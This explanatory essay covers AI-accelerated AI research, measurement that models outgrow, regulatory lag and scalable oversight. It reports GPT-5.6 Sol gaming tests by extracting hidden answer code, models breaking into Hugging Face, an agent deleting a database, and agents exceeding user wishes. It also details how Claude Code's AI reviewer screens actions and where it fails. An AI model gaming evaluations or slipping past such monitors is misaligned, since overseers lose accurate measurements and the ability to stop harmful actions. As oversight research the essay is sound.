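A more recent acceleration may have a different cause, which is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

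METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

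The figure of 1.9 compares rates of growth in index points, and nearly doubling that rate would more than double yearly growth in the time horizon. If the index kept its usual relation to the time horizon, the horizon's doubling time would fall from 129 days to about 68, and its yearly growth would rise from sevenfold to around fortyfold. Nobody has measured such a jump, and the calculation is subject to every doubt about the index. In particular, the 1.9 figure assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024.

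METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae. A simple split of the extra 0.9 times Anthropic's old pace would attribute about 0.7 to AI, so without AI the company would have moved at roughly 1.2 times its old pace.

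Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. The developers whom Demirer and colleagues followed similarly produced far more code but only slightly more releases.

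The estimate could be too high for other reasons. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its view of these obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion.

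Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, which ran to about 100 pages, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access and free use of their models. The finding was flattering to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, but awkward because its chief executive was calling for slower progress, so it is hard to tell which way the company's interest would have pushed the finding.

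The study also shows that public information can lag far behind developments inside AI companies. Mowshowitz points out that, based on the released models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

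### Forecasts of automated research

Mowshowitz reports that METR's study led many people to expect automated research sooner. He puts the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adds that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

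Todd's projection and METR's estimate both come from Anthropic's data, so neither gives the other much independent support. The projection also assumes that the trend will continue. If METR's estimate is right, some earlier forecasts were much too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasters who have just been surprised may have to change their dates again, to earlier or later ones.

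Naam thinks such forecasts overestimate the pace of progress. In their recent updates, the leaders of the AI Futures Project still project dramatic progress fairly soon. But inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. The data cover only four months at one company, though they come from real research work.

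A doubled pace does not by itself show that AI is close to doing research alone. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, though Mowshowitz also quotes its view that fully autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role. An assistant can save researchers a lot of time on a method it could not have invented. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a small example. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one well-defined task and compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

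Much of the disagreement about 2027 is over what happens once AI assistance has sped up everything else and new ideas are the slowest part. Progress could speed up again if models soon learn to supply those ideas. Otherwise, it will be limited by how fast people come up with them, and faster coding will help less and less. METR's November finding about useless test designs supports the second view for now, but models have improved quickly at most things that developers found a way to train them to do.

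A high score on the capability index does not guarantee that a model can do real work to an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### Tests that models outgrow

Measuring a model is a kind of oversight, and people can fall behind at it. In May 2026 METR added a notice that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just been measured at about 17 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a model passes nearly every task, its horizon might lie anywhere above the length of the longest one.

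Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. It considered none of these estimates robust. At the trend's usual pace, the time horizon would take more than a year and a half to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest.

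A shortage of evaluators delays the measurement of AI capability more than the length of each test does. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people must check suspicious results. With a doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon of the best models grows by only about 8% in two weeks. METR says it cannot cover every release, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. When Metavert consulted the page on 6 October, its last recorded update was from 8 May. If the trend had continued, the horizon would have more than doubled in those five months.

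The November measurements partly answer these complaints. The 16-hour limit applied to METR's old collection of tasks, and the much longer tasks it has since added should raise that limit. But METR presented the results in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to build. Timing three experts on a one-month task takes about 480 hours, and a useful collection needs dozens of tasks. In its January collection, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure the true time horizons of coming models. The staff member cited agents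 that had already built a web browser and a C compiler, very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

A narrower test became outdated even faster. It measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which matters to overseers because they can read only the reasoning it writes down. The test's designers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach half an hour by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, already above the 2028 forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on the test's tasks.

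When tests stop giving informative results, companies may survey their employees instead. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, but the model was too capable for most of the relevant tests. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's judgement of the risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

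## Whether institutions that adapt slowly fall further behind

METR can build new tests when models outgrow the old ones. A legislature that wants to replace an outdated law needs a proposal, a majority and usually a transition period, and many writers conclude that it must fall further and further behind. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. Institutions respond after a lag, and the lag does not get shorter.
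3. What needs governing changes as capability grows.
4. A rule fits the technology for which lawmakers drafted it.
5. Therefore the mismatch between the rules in force and the technology keeps growing.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn made the classic version of this argument in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to material things. When material culture changes, adaptive culture usually follows after a delay, which Ogburn called cultural lag. He wrote that Americans kept felling their forests for at least 25 years after they should have begun to conserve them.

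His most detailed case was industrial accidents. Machines injured many workers, but an injured worker who wanted compensation generally had to sue the employer. In Illinois, a state commission found that only 53% of workers who received compensation got it within two years. Eventually the American states passed laws that made payment almost automatic.

Ogburn also thought that technology grows roughly exponentially, though he gave no doubling time. According to the Society for the History of Technology, he reasoned that the more things there are to combine, the more new combinations are possible. He expected lags to pile up if material change kept accelerating. He also thought that institutions could change first with enough foresight, and he wanted researchers to measure the length and the harm of each lag separately.

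That lag is hard to measure objectively. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received the idea, reports that critics attacked it as subjective, and that it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. In the forest example, Ogburn counted the lag from the time when Americans *ought* to have changed their policy. Someone who cared more about farmland and less about floods would choose a later date and find a shorter lag.

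David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to act sooner. While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Even a legislature that could pass laws overnight would not know what harm a young technology will do. Institutions spend part of any response lag learning, and one that cuts this time is more likely to regulate the wrong thing.

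In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant called the gap between technology and law the pacing problem, with robotics and biotechnology among the fields he had in mind, according to Tekla Emborg in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, Marchant warned against 20-year statutes for technologies that nobody understands yet, "because they'll be obsolete in six months". He wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

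### A constant ratio and a growing difference

None of these writers calculated how far behind a slow institution would be. The growth factor 2^(L/d), where L is the response lag and d is the doubling time, gives an estimate. If a law takes three years and the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, the time horizon grows about 35-fold in those three years. With the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for the years since 2023, it grows about 330-fold.

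These numbers are large, but they do not grow from one law to the next. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, and each year a new rule takes effect that was written for the technology of three years earlier.

| Year | Capability the rule was drafted for | Actual capability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 28 |
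| 6 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 56 |

The difference doubles every year, while the ratio stays at eight and the rules stay three years behind. So the argument's conclusion follows only if the absolute difference is what matters. Sometimes it is, for example when the units are fraudulent phone calls that a program can make in an hour, because every call beyond the rule's reach does its own damage. But whether a rule still works usually depends on the ratio. A rule that tolerates a tenfold increase will tolerate an eightfold one in any year, so in those cases an institution that coped last decade would cope in the next.

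The ratio worsens only if the doubling time shortens or the lag lengthens. With a three-year lag, a fall in the doubling time from a year to six months raises the ratio from 8 to 64. To keep the ratio at 8, the institution would have to halve its lag as well. A better argument would therefore assume a doubling time that keeps shrinking instead of steady exponential growth. There is reasonable evidence that the doubling time has shortened in programming and mathematics over the last few years, and much less evidence for other work.

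The table also understates the gap for legislatures, which rarely update a law every year. If a rule is three years out of date when it takes effect and stays in place for another five, capability will have grown 256-fold since the rule was drafted. With one revision every five years, the ratio swings between 8 and 256, so the years between revisions can put a rule further out of date than the original delay did. The ratio still doesn't grow without limit as long as the revisions continue.

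### The dates of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the premise that institutions lag behind AI progress because its dates are on record. The earlier dates below come from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the later ones come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
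| December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member governments, adds provisions on general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its own version, with rules for generative models |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
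| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply |

The 2021 proposal dealt with systems built for particular purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Emborg takes this as proof that the EU has a pacing problem. The governments must have drafted their provisions on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though, because the Council of the EU (2022) announced its text six days later. But they left most of the substance to a later act, which was to specify how the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to such AI. Parliament's more detailed rules came after ChatGPT.

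Developers of such models first had duties under the Act two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and it took another year until anyone could enforce them. GPT-4 was the leading model when Parliament settled its position, and GPT-5 came out the month the duties began. On METR's revised tests, the first version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's was 214 minutes, about 60 times as long.

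These rules still have some use after a sixtyfold change. The Act's heaviest duties fall on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition moves as the models improve. Its rules on human oversight have become less useful, if Gardhouse and colleagues are right that they don't suit agents designed to work largely without people.

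The lag is much longer for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The rules for stand-alone systems will apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them. Negotiation took about half of that time, and the rest is the period after the Act entered into force, when these rules are public but not yet binding.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said that the technical standards and guidelines needed to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, which also mentions lobbying by large technology companies. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought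 the first deadline had been practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives the EU more time and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems remain too demanding.

In this case, the lag grew by sixteen months, which allows almost fivefold growth at a seven-month doubling time and about thirteenfold growth at 131 days. Software for screening applicants will not necessarily become harder to regulate in proportion, because much of the risk is unfair treatment, which simple programs can also inflict.

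The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The institutions had taken more than three years to pass the Act, but they delayed part of it in eight months because they had a deadline and most of them wanted the same thing.

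### When institutions have moved quickly

Other cases also suggest that L is not a fixed property of an institution. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT's arrival as an example of the pacing problem, since people were using it in schools, law and healthcare before there were policies for it. But Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after the release, which is very fast for a public authority. It lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and age checks.

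The US Securities and Exchange Commission responded to the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in only five weeks, before it had finished working out the cause. On 10 June it approved automatic trading pauses for large individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, at first for a six-month trial.

The EU did something similar in the Digital Omnibus, to which negotiators added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. They reached agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU, and the ban has applied since 2 December. California's motor vehicle department took six days to bar Waymo from freeways, and the organisers of STOC, the computer science conference, changed their submission rules for the next edition.

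The Italian, Californian and stock market regulators could act without a new law because legislators had given them broad powers years earlier, before anyone knew which events would call for them. Their measures were also narrow and easy to reverse. The EU's ban did need legislation, but a suitable bill was already on its way through Parliament. These examples suggest that institutions don't always need years to respond, but they don't show that comprehensive new laws can be made quickly. I doubt anyone could have written the whole AI Act in five weeks.

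Legislators can therefore speed up later responses by giving an agency broad powers in advance. The Digital Omnibus did some of this by letting the EU's AI Office open investigations, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties. Emborg wanted to go further and let the Commission add new areas to the list of high-risk uses without a new law.

Marchant's remedy is soft law: guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot enforce directly. Soft law is faster to write than binding law, but easier to abandon. It can work well, as when leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research that ignores agreed standards. But Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. If companies adopt a code within a month and then ignore it, oversight still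 lags behind the technology.

### Whether the law trails behind technology at all

Some scholars reject the idea of a race between technology and law. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argues in *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) against seeing technology as an outside force to which society can only react. Patents, public research funding and liability rules influence what companies build long before there is a product to regulate. Copyright law, for example, affects which texts a developer is willing to train a model on. These influences undermine the idea that institutions only respond to technology, but they are weaker evidence that institutions respond well, since a law can influence how a company builds a model without containing anything useful about what the finished model does.

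In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses separates four problems that people lump together when they complain that law is behind. A new kind of conduct may need a special rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. A new technology can cause all of these problems or none, so anyone who claims a lag should be able to name the rule and the problem. By this standard, Marchant's nanotechnology example is incomplete, because the lack of a special law is a lag only if the general laws on chemicals and product safety fail to deal with the risks.

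Dickinson's case for restraint in *Law Proofing the Future* rests on such general laws. The rules on fraud, negligence and contract don't mention any technology, so they don't go out of date when technology changes, and judges can extend them case by case. If Dickinson is right, the premise that a rule fits only the technology it was written for is false for much of the law. In the inequality 2^(L/d) > k, a ban on fraud has a very large k. Italy's action against ChatGPT supports this argument, since it relied on a general data protection law that predated the product.

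Currie and colleagues reply that AI strains general rules in ways that earlier technologies did not. Regulators and courts often lack the expertise to examine opaque models, and a model's risk depends on how it is used. A customer service chatbot may be harmless until somebody uses it for mental health advice. Liability also has limits unrelated to AI. It normally applies after the harm, and only if the victim can find someone who is responsible and able to pay.

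Ogburn's accident case is awkward for Dickinson too. Employers' liability was a general rule that applied to factories without redrafting, but it left injured workers waiting for years. A special statute solved the problem. A general rule can remain valid and still work badly once a technology multiplies the number of cases.

### Effects that follow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that what needs governing changes as AI becomes more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Most effects on society come with this last step. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan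 and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

If AI's effects follow adoption, the formula should use the doubling time of adoption. Suppose use of AI in some field doubles every three years. If a law takes three years to draft and pass, use will have doubled in that time, compared with a 35-fold or 330-fold increase in capability. Most legislatures could cope with a doubling in use.

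The figures for 2026 fit this view fairly well. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, so that share can double only twice more. Gallup's November report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Meanwhile, the models' time horizons were growing several-fold a year.

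Adoption varies widely around these averages, though. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write most of the code changes. Consumers can also take up a product much faster than firms. Emborg notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas Facebook needed four and a half years. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory, but it is enough to create problems for a school. The share of businesses using AI also doesn't capture changes in how they use it. A business counted as a user in both years may have moved from a chatbot that drafts letters to an agent that sends them.

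Some dangers do not depend on how widely AI is adopted. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the number of customers they had was irrelevant. A single criminal with a capable model can do serious damage even if every hospital and bank in the country avoids AI. The objection therefore works well for employment, education and most business regulation, where lawmakers probably have more time than the capability charts suggest. But capability remains a better guide than adoption to the risk of deliberate misuse and of accidents in AI companies' own laboratories, which worried many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

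### Delay that does some good

Some of the delay in slow institutions is deliberate. Consultations, second votes and transition periods give people time to find mistakes and prepare, and Amodei himself thinks a law from 2023 would probably have targeted the wrong things. Dickinson adds that early rules can lock in early designs and protect large companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, while its biggest competitors could afford to comply. Faster rule-making can also reduce democratic legitimacy, as Emborg acknowledges, if the Commission decides matters that elected representatives would otherwise vote on. The EU limits this loss by letting Parliament and the Council object to such decisions or take the power back.

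This challenges the assumption that a mismatch is always a failure, but it doesn't refute any premise of the argument. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of a bad rule by more than the harm a rule would have prevented in the meantime. Suppose a badly aimed law would cost €1 billion, and a year of study reduces the chance of passing one from 40% to 30%. The study then saves an expected €100 million. If the unregulated technology does €50 million of preventable harm a year, lawmakers should wait. If the harm doubles annually, it reaches €200 million after two years, and they should then stop waiting unless they are learning much faster than before.

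Rapid change also weakens the case for waiting because what lawmakers learn about this year's models may not hold for next year's. They could study for a long time without becoming any better prepared. They would do better with rules that are easy to correct. The American share-trading pauses began as a trial, and Italy's ban lasted four weeks, so a mistake in either would have done relatively little harm.

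### A century of change in a decade

The lag would matter far more if technology in general sped up while people did not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after nuclear fission is discovered. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

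If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is the most severe form of the lag argument, because the doubling time (d) shrinks to a tenth while the lag (L) stays the same, which raises the ratio 2^(L/d) to the tenth power. If a technology used to double while an institution prepared a law, it would instead grow by a factor of 1,024.

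They consider a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not, on several assumptions:

- AI systems become able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades and possibly much sooner.
- After that, total research effort, human and artificial, grows at least 600-fold in ten years. It has to grow so much because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.
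- Experiments, laboratories and equipment do not hold research back too much. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario has ten-million-fold growth.
- Countries and companies do not agree to slow down.

The case depends on present trends continuing for a long time, but not on AI improving itself in an accelerating loop, to which they give roughly even odds. They estimate that at current rates the research effort of AI systems would grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace points in the same direction, but it concerns one company's AI models, and a tenfold acceleration of technology as a whole is a far bigger claim.

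MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress is also an average over all fields. They argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply enough progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. Then a medicines regulator might see little change, while the authorities responsible for software and computer security would be overwhelmed. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies, since people could take a long time to start using a century's worth of inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by predicting that robots would eventually build factories and more robots without much human labour, which would remove one of the usual limits on adoption.

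The remaining assumption is that human decision-making keeps roughly its present pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI advisers to help, but they think the speed of human brains and the fixed timetables of institutions would still limit how fast decisions are made. A parliament could receive an excellent analysis in a minute and then need months to debate it, unless its members were willing to act on advice they had not had time to examine.

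## Speeding up oversight with sampling and automated review

Members of a parliament who don't have time to read a whole AI analysis before they vote could check a few of its claims at random, check the ones that would do the most damage if they were false, or have another AI check them all. People who oversee AI agents can do the same. When outputs arrive faster than people can check them, the backlog grows only if a person has to check every one.

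### Checking a random sample

Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, and people have time to review 1,000 of them. They choose the 1,000 at random and judge each one perfectly. If just one of the million actions is harmful, the chance that the reviewers catch it is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. If h actions are harmful, the chance of catching at least one is very nearly

1 − (1 − 0.001)^h

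| Harmful actions per day | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

When 1,000 actions are harmful and the reviewers catch one, the other 999 still go ahead, but the reviewers now know something is wrong and can look for the cause. If the same fault produces 1,000 harmful actions every day, they have a 95% chance of noticing it within three days. Sampling therefore works well for common faults that do modest damage each time, such as an agent that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong. It is nearly useless against a single disaster like the deletion of PocketOS's database, because people would need to review 950,000 of the million actions to have a 95% chance of catching a particular one.

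Measuring an error rate by random sampling takes no more work as volume grows, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen actions all turn out to be harmless, people can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all actions are harmful, whether the agents took a million actions or a billion. But at a million actions a day, 0.3% could still mean 3,000 harmful actions a day, and a clean sample cannot rule out that one of them is catastrophic.

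The 63% chance of noticing at least one of the 1,000 harmful actions also optimistically assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful action they check. Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, even early in a session. At that rate, the chance would fall to 16%.

### Ranking actions by risk

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on harmless actions. If a program can estimate each action's risk, people can concentrate on the riskiest ones. At Meta, a machine-learning model estimates how likely each code change is to cause an incident in the company's live products. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

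With a score that good, 600 of the 1,000 harmful actions would be among the 100,000 riskiest. Reviewers who sampled 1,000 actions from that group would catch six harmful ones on average instead of one, and would almost certainly catch at least one. If only one action were harmful, their chance of catching it would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, so they would still almost certainly miss it.

Ranking relies on future harm resembling the past harm from which the score was learned. In Meta's example, 40% of the changes that cause incidents are outside the flagged group, and a new kind of fault could raise that share above half. Reviewers can guard against this by using some of their checks, perhaps 100 of the 1,000, on a random sample of actions rated as safe. They also need that sample in case an agent learns to make harmful actions look ordinary, because the agent cannot predict which actions will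 be sampled.

Meta uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. Its reviewers were falling behind. Within a year, the average change by a human developer doubled in size and the number of changes per developer rose by half, while the share that people reviewed within a day fell. Under the new system, called RADAR, a change from Meta's main AI coding tool has to pass several checks. The standing instructions that produced it must have caused no incidents for 60 days, and its risk score must be low. A language model then checks the code and must classify it, with enough confidence, as containing only safe kinds of change, such as the removal of unused code. A person reviews any change that shows a warning sign. Approved changes take effect after a delay so that a person can still reject them, and a daily cap limits how many changes each set of instructions can add.

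RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and put 331,000 of them into use. Compared with other changes, these caused incidents a fiftieth as often, and developers reverted them a third as often. Meta gave RADAR the changes that were least likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In the example above, even if nobody reviewed any changes, those outside the riskiest tenth would cause incidents less than a thirteenth as often as those inside it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of random assignment limits their conclusions. Meta could learn more by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

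### What an AI reviewer does

RADAR handles only low-risk code. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code, where an AI reviewer now takes the place of most requests for human approval. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which worked as follows:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
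2. Every other action goes to a reviewing model before it takes effect. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the web pages and files that the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.
3. The model gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block the action if in doubt.
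4. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons through the case at greater length. It has to work out what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise the agent to delete branches that colleagues share.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a person.

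In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

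If these rates held for the million actions above, the AI reviewer would have an 83% chance of stopping a single harmful action, compared with 0.1% for the random sample. The strongest argument for automated review is that it can catch rare disasters that sampling misses. It would also block about 4,000 harmless actions a day, four times as many as the human reviewers could examine, which is why a blocked agent first tries another approach by itself. But people get involved only after repeated blocks, so they never see a dangerous action that the AI reviewer approves.

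Later tests gave better results. In the experiment with paid testers, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system with artificial cases designed to deceive it, and the share of them that it missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Because the cases were designed to deceive, the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

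### Faster decisions without better reviews

The broadest evidence on AI reviewers comes from open-source software. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed code changes in 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. The study divided each project's history into three periods: one without generative AI reviewers, one with language models that only comment on code, and one with AI agents that can also look up other files and run tools.

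In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code before AI to about 6 in the agent period. In projects that adopted agents rapidly, it fell from 10.4 days to about 5.9. It did not change significantly in projects that had already relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers.

Quality did not improve along with speed. Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as a very large change, a missing description or a single reviewer who handles at least half of an author's changes. They found at least one in 69% to 76% of changes that only people reviewed, depending on the type of project and the period, and in 78% to 94% of those with AI involvement. Most of the difference came from repeated use of the same reviewer. A project that has one AI tool review everything will show this sign automatically, so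 the higher figures are weak evidence that the reviews were worse. The researchers did not count the faults that reviewers missed, and their comparison cannot show whether AI caused the differences.

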